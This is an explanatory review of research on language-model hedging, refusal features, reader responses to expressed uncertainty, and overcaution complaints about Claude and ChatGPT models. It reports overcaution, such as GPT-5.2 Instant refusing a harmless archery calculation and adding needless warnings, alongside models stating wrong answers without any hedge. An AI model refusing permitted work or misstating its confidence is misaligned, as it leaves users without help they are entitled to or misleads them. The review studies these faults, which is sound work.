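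An intervention can change a model's behaviour without showing how the model normally works. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using Ferrando and colleagues' features in Gemma 2. A strong push on the unknown-name feature again had a large effect, raising abstention on unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%.

They then changed the feature only at the name itself. Setting it to a high but naturally occurring value raised abstention by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the extreme value that the published method reaches raised abstention by 12 points. Copying the feature's natural value from a question about an unfamiliar name into one about a familiar name produced only about 12% of the usual difference in abstention between the two.

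A broader measure worked better in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li took the average difference between the model's internal states on known and unknown names. Copying each unfamiliar name's value on this measure into a question about a familiar name reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Copying values from familiar names into questions about unfamiliar ones removed only 7% of that difference, so the model probably has other mechanisms that produce the same refusal.

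*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, a simple classifier could perfectly separate fake names from real ones using the models' internal states. Shifting those states along the direction the classifier used barely affected refusals, so a signal that identifies unfamiliar names does not necessarily cause a model to decline.

These results weaken the case for any single "unknown" feature as the cause of refusals. They don't refute the Haiku circuit, which consists of several groups of features in a different model. However, the interventions used to test that circuit also pushed features unnaturally hard. None of the later studies traced a newer Claude model. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their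 account of this circuit rests mainly on four names and two short questions.

### Refusals and hedges

The Haiku study explains how a reply begins, and its figures count the word "I" as the start of a refusal, though a hedged answer can also start with "I", as in "I think". A reply can also open like a refusal and then not decline the question. Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of those replies declined the question. Forcing the model to write the opening words, without changing its internal state, gave the same result.

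Haiku came closer to hedging in one reply about Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the activity of the "known answer" features fivefold, it described him as a researcher who had written several papers but said it couldn't confidently give a title. But this was a single reply, produced by altering the model's internal activity, and they didn't test whether the circuit controls phrases such as "I think".

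Ferrando and colleagues found a better candidate for a signal behind hedges. In a chat version of Gemma, a separate feature, active just before the model answered, predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. This analysis excluded refusals, so the errors were all in answers the model gave. In ordinary text, the feature responds to undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers did not measure whether boosting the feature would make the model hedge.

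## Whether hedges mark errors, and how readers take them

Users never see the internal feature in Gemma that predicted wrong answers, only phrases such as "I think" and "might". Those phrases protect a reader only if the model uses them more often on wrong answers than on right ones and the reader trusts a hedged answer less than a plain one. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

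### Questions with the subject left out

*Wrong with Confidence* tests where hedges appear in answers from five models that anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before they scored any answers, which makes it harder to pick an analysis because its result is striking.

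They used 142 factual questions, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects such as medicine. Each had two versions with the same correct answer. The full version named its subject and the shortened version left the name out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened question doesn't identify the chief, so a model should ask whom the user means. If it names a tribe anyway, an honest answer would make clear that it is guessing.

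The five models gave 1,420 replies in all. Their instructions asked for accurate and concise answers but didn't mention confidence, so any hedges were the models' own. The researchers always used each model's most probable wording. They turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models and set it to the lowest available level for the other three.

Two of the researchers then sorted the answers by wording. An answer with "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, and one with "definitely" as assertive. Everything else counted as "qualified", including plain statements and answers with milder words such as "likely" or "generally".

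### Where the hedges fell

The models answered 98.3% of questions that named their subject, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. They asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time when the question didn't name its subject. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Working back from the published percentages gives roughly these counts:

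| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

The hedges are a weak sign of error. A reader who looked up only the hedged answers would check 17% of all answers and catch 25% of the errors, while checking the same number at random would catch 17% of them. Of the answers left unchecked, 40% would still be wrong.

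The AUROC of 0.56 expresses the same weakness. For a signal that is either present or absent, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two hedging rates:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

The published figure is slightly lower because it also takes account of the assertive answers.

Of the hedged answers, 36% were correct, which alone doesn't make them over-hedged. A reader who takes "I think" to mean a 60% chance of being correct would have expected more of them to be right, so by that standard the hedges were too weak. The bigger fault was that 390 wrong answers had no hedge.

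Leaving the subject out of a question hardly changed how often the models hedged their wrong answers. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The same back-calculation shows that unhedged answers were wrong about 35% of the time on full questions and nearly half the time on shortened ones. Readers had no way of noticing that unhedged answers were less reliable when the model had less information.

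The model stated its assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of its 471 answers to shortened questions. "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" would have been more useful than "I think he was an Apache", because it tells the user what to correct.

Gemma 4 31B did not hedge on 60.8% of its errors, and Nemotron 3 Super did not hedge on 82.5% of its errors. Gemma 4 may have placed its hedges better, or it may have just hedged more often. These figures cover only errors, so they fit both explanations.

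### How far the result reaches

An answer containing "likely" counted as unhedged, so the share of errors without any sign of doubt was lower than the reported 75.3%. The two raters also disagreed often when they first judged the wording. After rereading the definitions, they scored it again and agreed completely. This shows that they came to apply the same rule, but not that ordinary readers would interpret the answers the same way.

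The researchers also relabelled some of the data after releasing figures based on the original labels. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers reviewed 468 replies with an AI system's help and reclassified 247 as abstentions. The correction was sensible because these requests often begin with "I'm not sure which", and counting them as wrong answers would probably have added hedged errors and made hedging look more informative than it was. The researchers published every original label, but such a large correction, made after scoring, weakens the protection that registering the plan was meant to give.

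Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models were not given, and the models got nearly all of them wrong. Without those questions, the error rates fall to 34.1% on full questions and 48.8% on shortened ones.

The low reasoning settings matter more for how widely the result applies. A model that reasoned longer might notice that nobody had named a chief. It might still answer without hedging, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedges. The test included no model from Anthropic and no proprietary model from OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show how well the hedges in Claude or ChatGPT mark errors.

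Hedges can match accuracy more closely than they did here. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines a system in which a Qwen or Llama model states what it knows separately from what its documents say. The table gives the share of those statements that were correct.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
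| No such phrase | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls with each step down in confidence, and the gaps are large. But 67% of Qwen's answers and 29% of Llama's contained none of these phrases, so many readers would have had no wording to judge reliability by. The system also used a very well calibrated numerical confidence score, which may have improved the models' choice of phrases.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

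A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, a regular user could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are that consistent. They compared each phrase with the model's internal confidence, not with the facts, so their study concerns faithful hedging.

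They took confidence in a sentence to be the share of resampled replies that didn't contradict it. The value of a phrase is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it:

$$\text{value}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

Here *E* is the phrase and *S* is the number of sentences *s* in which it appears. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase with its own value.

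They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets and used seven measures of consistency.

| Measure | What it captures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a dataset | How far a phrase's value is from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Error across datasets | The same, with new sentences from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
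| Drift | How much a phrase's value varies between datasets, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread | How much different phrases vary within one dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank agreement | Whether phrases keep the same order between datasets (1 is identical) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Link with accuracy | Whether a phrase's value is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07 to 0.70 |
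| Link with faithfulness | Whether it is higher on datasets where the wording, as people read it, better matches internal confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Phrases kept their meaning fairly well within a dataset but less well across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question would misjudge it by about 26 percentage points, on average, on another kind. For many of the models, a phrase stood for higher confidence on easier datasets, so "probably" partly reflected how hard the whole dataset was.

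The phrases also had similar values. The two Gemini 3 models had a spread of just 0.08. If their phrases averaged 80% confidence, most would lie within about six points of that figure, so a reader would learn little from the choice of phrase. This makes their low errors less impressive, because a model that is usually confident can have a small error even when all its phrases have nearly the same value.

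Rank agreement is better, at 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models, but much of it comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed the same for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore rely more on whether a sentence is hedged than on which hedge it uses.

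Larger models within a family generally used phrases more consistently but distinguished less between them. Earlier research had found that telling models they had good insight into their own uncertainty brings their hedges closer to human usage, but this prompt reduced the spread between phrases in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on.

Liu and Cohan instructed the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would hedge unasked. Liu and Cohan also didn't test models trained with the methods that Damani, Eikema and others have used to improve stated confidence or hedges.

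### "I'm not sure, but..." on medical questions

Even a well-placed hedge is no use if readers ignore it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how 404 people in the United States responded to hedges in a search assistant's answers. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including web search. The assistant was fictional, but its answers, four right and four wrong, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing with few changes.

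The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw no AI answers, and another saw answers without hedges. In the other two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Because they were placed at random, the hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

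| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Trust, as willingness to use it (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges reduced agreement, confidence and willingness to use the assistant, and improved accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of the four. Neither kind of hedge changed participants' beliefs about how competent or honest the assistant was.

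Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording has the stronger effect, but the evidence for this is limited. When they compared the two hedged groups directly, only willingness to use the assistant differed significantly. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. The drop was smaller in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%. The first-person hedges may have made people warier of the assistant even when it didn't hedge.

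Random hedges probably improved accuracy because they led people to check the answers. When the assistant hedged in the first person, the share of people who said they had done their own web search rose from 23.0% to 34.1%. Agreeing less with right and wrong answers by the same amount would not have changed people's accuracy, because the assistant was right exactly half the time.

An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. It gives the share of people whose final answer was correct, separately for questions the assistant got right and questions it got wrong.

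| | Assistant right: plain | Assistant right: hedged | Assistant wrong: plain | Assistant wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedging led some people to abandon right answers, but it led more to abandon wrong ones. Since the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, people must have used other evidence. Even so, people who saw hedges did no better overall than people who had no AI answers, 92.9% of whom did their own searches.

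Most participants interpreted the hedges much as a developer would want. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the hedged groups said it couldn't settle the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was avoiding liability.

The experiment took place in September 2023 and used an assistant that was right half the time, which is far worse than most people would now expect. Participants were also paid to answer set questions rather than looking into their own symptoms.

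### A calculation with random hedges

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, to a reader who doesn't check them. The reader accepts 90% of plain answers and 50% of hedged ones.

If the assistant hedges 40 answers at random, about 28 of the hedges fall on right answers and 12 on wrong ones. The reader then accepts

$$42 \times 0.9 + 28 \times 0.5 = 51.8 \text{ right answers}$$

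$$18 \times 0.9 + 12 \times 0.5 = 22.2 \text{ wrong answers}$$

Both figures are 74% of the total, down from 90% without hedges. The reader has become more suspicious of all the answers, but 70% of the accepted ones are still right. Now suppose the assistant still hedges 40 answers, but 24 of those are wrong.

| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
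|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 40, at random | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| 40, with 24 on errors | 81% | 58% | 76% |

The benefit is the gap between how often the reader accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It is the product of two differences:

$$\text{gap} = (h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}) \times (a_{\text{plain}} - a_{\text{hedged}})$$

The *h* terms are the shares of wrong and right answers that the assistant hedges, and the *a* terms are the shares of plain and hedged answers that the reader accepts. If either difference is zero, hedging doesn't help the reader separate right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the gap is (0.80 − 0.23) × (0.90 − 0.50), or about 23 points.

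The five open models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the first difference is only 0.136. The same reader would accept these models' right answers about 5 points more often than their wrong ones. Greater caution from readers can't make up for badly placed hedges, because even a reader who accepted every plain answer and no hedged ones would have a gap of less than 14 points.

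Readers' responses to hedges also vary widely. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, reliance fell by about 80 points when the assistant hedged. With the five models' hedges, a drop that size would give a gap of 11 points. In the medical experiment, agreement fell by only 6 to 14 points, which would give a gap of at most 2 points. These estimates are rough because they combine different tasks and measures of acceptance, but they show how little of the available benefit may reach a user.

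### Confidence labels that ignored correctness

A larger experiment produced the pattern in the random row. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

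The confidence signal was usually a label ("high" or "low") or a percentage (85% or 30%). One version used source icons and prose, such as a remark that few sources gave the same plant-care instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 with a low one. The researchers found no sign that this effect differed between right and wrong answers.

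The effect was small, at 0.15 of a point. Right answers also scored only about 0.15 higher than wrong ones, even though one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day. People could barely tell which answers were right, and the confidence signal couldn't help them because it was unrelated to correctness.

Warren and colleagues found no clear difference between prose, labels and percentages in how accurate people thought the answers were. But the study is a weak test of ordinary hedges. The prose on the physics problem warned of possible disagreement in "the math world", which doesn't suit a problem about Newton's second law. Each person also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how reliable the signal was.

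The researchers' interviews with eight AI users suggest another reason for the small effect. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way will check less than the number justifies.

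After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was right. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may do better to err toward low confidence. But trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher. Their results also count against the suggestion, because a low-confidence signal made people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones.

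### Hedges that fall on the errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tests what well-placed hedges could achieve. The researchers showed 210 people the messages from a puzzle in which an AI system placed pieces by following a partner's instructions. The participants rated how likely each move was to be correct and decided whether to accept it. In one condition, the researchers put hedges on every wrong move and no others. In another, the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went.

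| Messages | Perceived correctness (0 to 100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| Detailed description of the move | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedges on the wrong moves | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| Hedges from the system's own uncertainty | 61.5 | 50.2% |
| Board visible | 53.7 | 30.1% |

The system placed 36% of the pieces correctly in these puzzles, and people who saw generic messages overestimated that share by about 42 percentage points. Hedges on the errors cut that gap by roughly half and worked almost as well as letting people see the board.

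The system's own hedges were less useful. They made people more doubtful in general but didn't help them tell right moves from wrong ones in the same way. Some of the benefit also came from detail, since a fuller description of the move reduced acceptance of errors even without a hedge. The condition with the system's own hedges was exploratory and had only 42 participants, but the comparison suggests that a large part of the problem was where the system placed its hedges, because readers responded well to warranted ones.

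With feedback after every round, players in Zhou and colleagues' game partly learned which hedges to trust. Users of AI assistants might also learn this over time, but most get no feedback on a date or a drug dose unless they look it up.

### When the assistant is usually right

The medical experiment also allows a rough estimate of what badly placed hedges would do to a more accurate assistant. With a first-person hedge, people lost 3.0 points of accuracy when the assistant was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the average change is

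$$8.4(1-p) - 3.0p$$

This is positive only when *p* is below about 74%. The impersonal hedge lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so its limit is about 57%. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, randomly placed first-person hedges would lower users' accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 10.

These limits come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and they assume that people would react to a better assistant in the same way. People might check its hedged answers less often, which would save time but leave more errors uncorrected. They might also come to ignore its hedges altogether, including those on the few answers it gets wrong.

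## Excess caution in released assistants

Commercial models have also drawn complaints about excess caution. In 2026, outside testers said Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious when making forecasts. The same year, developers said their own models were too cautious, Claude Mythos Preview when describing itself and ChatGPT when adding caveats to everyday answers.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the New York turnout

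FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, tests models on questions whose answers are already known. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's second benchmark, a set of 1,417 questions about politics, economics, court cases and other events in late 2025. The models answered each question with a probability and could search only a stored copy of the web from before the events.

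One question was whether New Yorkers would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in the November 2025 mayoral election. According to FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Opus found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that the historical ratio of general-election to primary ballots was 1.22. It then calculated:

$$1.1 \text{ million} \times 1.22 = 1.34 \text{ million}$$

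This was above the threshold, but Opus called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at only 25%. Turnout was 2.2 million, the highest in a city election for more than 50 years, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board's *Voter Analysis Report*. Because the event happened, the 25% forecast has a Brier score of 0.56, while a 60% forecast would have scored 0.16.

Opus was right that the ratio was unstable, as it fell from about 3.5 in 2009 to 1.6 in 2013 and 1.2 in 2021. But instability is a reason to be less sure of either answer. If the best estimate is 1.34 million, doubt about it should move the forecast towards 50%, not below it. The table shows this for errors that follow a bell curve centred on 1.34 million.

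| Typical error in the estimate | Chance of more than 1.3 million ballots |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 66% |
| 200,000 | 58% |
| 400,000 | 54% |

A forecast of 25% makes sense only if the best estimate was below 1.3 million. With a typical error of 100,000, for example, the best estimate would have to be about 1.23 million.

A low forecast was defensible, but the instability of the ratio doesn't justify it. The candidates in the Democratic primary received about 1.07 million first-round votes, and multiplying that by 1.22 gives 1.31 million, barely above the threshold. General-election turnout had also been between 1.10 and 1.15 million in 2009, 2013 and 2021, even though primary turnout varied a great deal, which made 1.3 million look unlikely. But the 2025 primary had drawn nearly as many voters as those general elections, and its runner-up, Andrew Cuomo, was running again in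 November as an independent.

FutureSearch calls the forecast underconfident because Opus backed away from its own calculation. But by giving 25%, Opus was 75% confident in the wrong answer. Two of FutureSearch's other examples are more extreme. Opus gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although it had identified the route by which the resolution later passed. It also gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, and President Trump called President Maduro a few weeks later. Opus doubted its own reasoning in these cases, but it wasn't hedging, because it was too sure that nothing would change.

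### Why the worst forecasts can't show general underconfidence

These examples come from an audit in which expert human forecasters examined 130 of Opus's forecasts. About half were the least accurate 5% on the benchmark. The rest were the 5% that scored worst compared with a stronger system, which FutureSearch built by combining several techniques, such as averaging repeated forecasts. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 and judged most of the forecasts high quality. The error types Liptay and colleagues list include retreating from a good forecast to a more conservative one, but they don't say how often this happened.

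Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks biased when judged only by its worst forecasts. Suppose it gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. The Brier score is 0.81 for each of those ten forecasts and 0.01 for each of the other 90. An auditor who reviewed only the worst forecasts would see those ten, and each would look too doubtful, although no other single probability for all 100 events would have produced a better overall score.

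Comparing Opus with a stronger system reduces this problem, because the stronger system didn't know the outcomes either. For example, Opus gave a Brazilian recycling bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house, while the stronger system gave it 70% because Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit. The bill passed. But the researchers measured the gap between the two systems by their scores, which depend on the outcomes, so this part of the sample is also biased toward forecasts that went wrong by chance.

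The audit also found overconfident forecasts. Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike by Nigerian university staff because it took a union leader's threat at face value, but no new strike took place. It also gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, and the peso lost about 5%. FutureSearch lists the peso forecast as underconfident, but it was plainly overconfident.

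A general tendency has to be measured on all the questions, and Liptay and colleagues report the necessary figures. They divide each Brier score into parts, which fit the standard formula:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration} - \text{refinement} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, so higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened and is the same for every model that answers the same questions.

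| Model | Brier score | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Opus was well calibrated. A squared gap of 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between its forecasts and how often the events happened. Correcting the whole gap, whether from overconfidence or underconfidence, would improve its Brier score only from 0.131 to 0.126. So underconfidence can't have been a large general fault, though an average could hide opposite errors on different kinds of question. Grok was even better calibrated but had the worst overall score, because its forecasts distinguished less well between events that happened and events that didn't.

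The calibration term doesn't show the direction of the remaining errors. Liptay and colleagues write that the leading models' calibration curves have a "sag", like those of human forecasters on prediction markets. The word suggests that the curves are below the line of perfect calibration, which would mean that events happened less often than the models forecast, the opposite of what went wrong in New York.

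The stronger system's explanations gave more prominence to doubt than Opus's did. Considering why the forecast might turn out wrong was among their three most prominent features on 38% of questions, compared with 9.5% for Opus. The set structure of the stronger system's explanations exaggerates this difference, but there is no sign that less doubt would have made Opus more accurate.

Scepticism about change is also often right. On a later version of the benchmark, which FutureSearch ran from June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single model. Most of its largest wins over other models were correct "no" forecasts on questions with a deadline. Training a model to trust every calculation that points to change could make forecasts like these less accurate.

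### Claude Mythos Preview on its own experience

The complaint about Claude Mythos Preview concerns its hedging about its own nature, a question that has no agreed answer. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but it published a system card that describes how the model talks about itself. When asked about its experiences, Mythos Preview often gave replies such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". It also raised the subject without prompting, for example when two copies of the model talked to each other.

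Anthropic looked for the origin of these phrases with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The search often led to passages about whether AI models are conscious, in data written to shape Claude's character, that treated the question as uncertain. Anthropic found this unsurprising because it uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and the constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. In it, Anthropic aims neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude's interests matter morally, and says Claude can acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness.

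Anthropic considered it appropriate for Mythos Preview to say that it doesn't know, because a model probably can't observe its own workings reliably. The model's wording varied, and the search also led to other kinds of training data, such as examples of models explaining their capabilities. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model wasn't only repeating a memorised script. But it called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and, in some cases, "overly performative". It said it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such statements.

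The complaint about Mythos Preview is that it dwells on its doubt about its own consciousness and dramatises it. This is a different fault from over-hedging on facts, because nobody can count how often the model is right about its consciousness, so measures that compare hedges with correct answers don't apply.

Mythos Preview didn't hedge everything it said. Anthropic staff found it opinionated, less likely than earlier models to give way when they disagreed with it, and sometimes overconfident. When Anthropic asked it 25 times whether it endorsed the constitution, every reply began with "yes". Every reply also included a specific and useful caveat, that it is circular to ask a model to judge the document that shaped it.

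Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, interviewed two earlier versions of the model 259 times. The model usually qualified its descriptions of feelings with phrases such as "something that functions like" an emotion. It said it was unsure whether it was conscious, but usually gave a qualified "yes" when interviewers pressed for a more definite answer. It also consistently reported wanting to hedge less.

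### Trained doubt and reasoned doubt

OpenAI's written guidance on consciousness is close to Anthropic's. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI treats AI consciousness as an open question and asks the assistant not to confidently claim or deny that it has experiences. OpenAI also asks it not to raise the subject unprompted, which would rule out the behaviour that Anthropic found excessive.

OpenAI's models don't always follow this guidance. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, an essay, compares how three assistants replied when asked whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 said it didn't know. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they didn't think so, and GPT-5.4 added that simulating introspection isn't the same as having experiences. All three developers face the same unsettled science, so the replies probably differ more because of training than evidence.

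The essay distinguishes two ways a model could come to express doubt. Training might reward uncertain replies and penalise confident ones, or the model might learn why Anthropic is uncertain and reach the same view while remaining free to disagree. The constitution describes something like the second process, since it invites Claude to question it. But Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, has said the company aims for Claude to express uncertainty that reflects Anthropic's own, and that such replies are "overwhelmingly shaped" by training.

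The essay argues that the difference matters because a belief merely imposed by developers may be brittle. Its example is Chinese models whose training makes them deny facts they appear to know. If Claude's doubt was imposed in this way, it conflicts with the hope expressed in the constitution that Claude's values will be its own.

The origin of the reply matters less to a user who wants to know whether AI models are conscious, because "I don't know" describes the evidence accurately even if the model learned to say it by rote. But the hedge would be unfaithful if Mythos Preview leaned towards "yes" internally and training had taught it to say "I don't know". The qualified "yes" that Eleos obtained fits that explanation, but the pressure of the interview could also have produced it. Influence functions can't show which explanation is right, because they identify the data behind a phrase but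 not what the model would have said without that data.

Hedging seems to have persisted in later models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the welfare findings for the July 2026 model, reports that the model often hedged and was reluctant to take positions on such issues, similar to other recent Claude models.

### ChatGPT's caveats

OpenAI tried more directly to remove caution from its most-used model. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a March 3 update to ChatGPT, says that users had found the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, overly cautious or preachy. The new version was meant to refuse fewer questions it could safely answer and to leave out unnecessary caveats.

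In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant opens with a refusal to help anyone hit a real target at long range, then lists safer things it could do. GPT-5.3 Instant starts on the calculation. It estimates a range of about 845 metres without air resistance and adds that real arrows usually reach only 200 to 350 metres. The new model dropped the warning about misuse but kept the caveat about real arrows, which affects the answer.

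Another of OpenAI's examples shows that a model can be too cautious about safety and still be overconfident about facts. Asked for the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets without hedging, although Soto had signed a year earlier. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker, whose deal with the Los Angeles Dodgers was from that offseason. Removing the older model's safety warnings would not have fixed its error, which called for better information or a hedge.

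OpenAI also reported fewer false statements on questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects, and on real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

| Questions | Reduction with web search | Reduction without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and similar | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users flagged | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These are relative reductions, so if an earlier model had made false statements in 10% of its answers, a cut of 26.8% would leave 7.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how reliable the model is. On these tests, the model used fewer caveats without making more false statements, but the figures don't show whether the dropped caveats had been attached to right or wrong answers.

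Results on health questions are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI grades against criteria written for each one. The overall score fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%. The new model scored 4.0 points higher on hedging when no further information could have settled the matter and 4.4 points higher on asking for important missing details, but 10.1 points lower on asking for details before referring someone for care. A model can therefore use fewer caveats overall and place its hedges better, yet get worse at another kind of caution.

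### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Cutting caveats could do the most harm in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is an AI and isn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4%, then 7.5%, then 0.97% for 2025 models, with none from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

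The 2022 baseline is weak because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year also differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. The decline is clear among the models tested, but its size depends on which models Sharma and colleagues chose for each year.

They also tested medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Their figures for individual models don't fit the 2025 average. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images that year, depending on the image type, and the average across the year's four models, weighted equally, would be about 10%.

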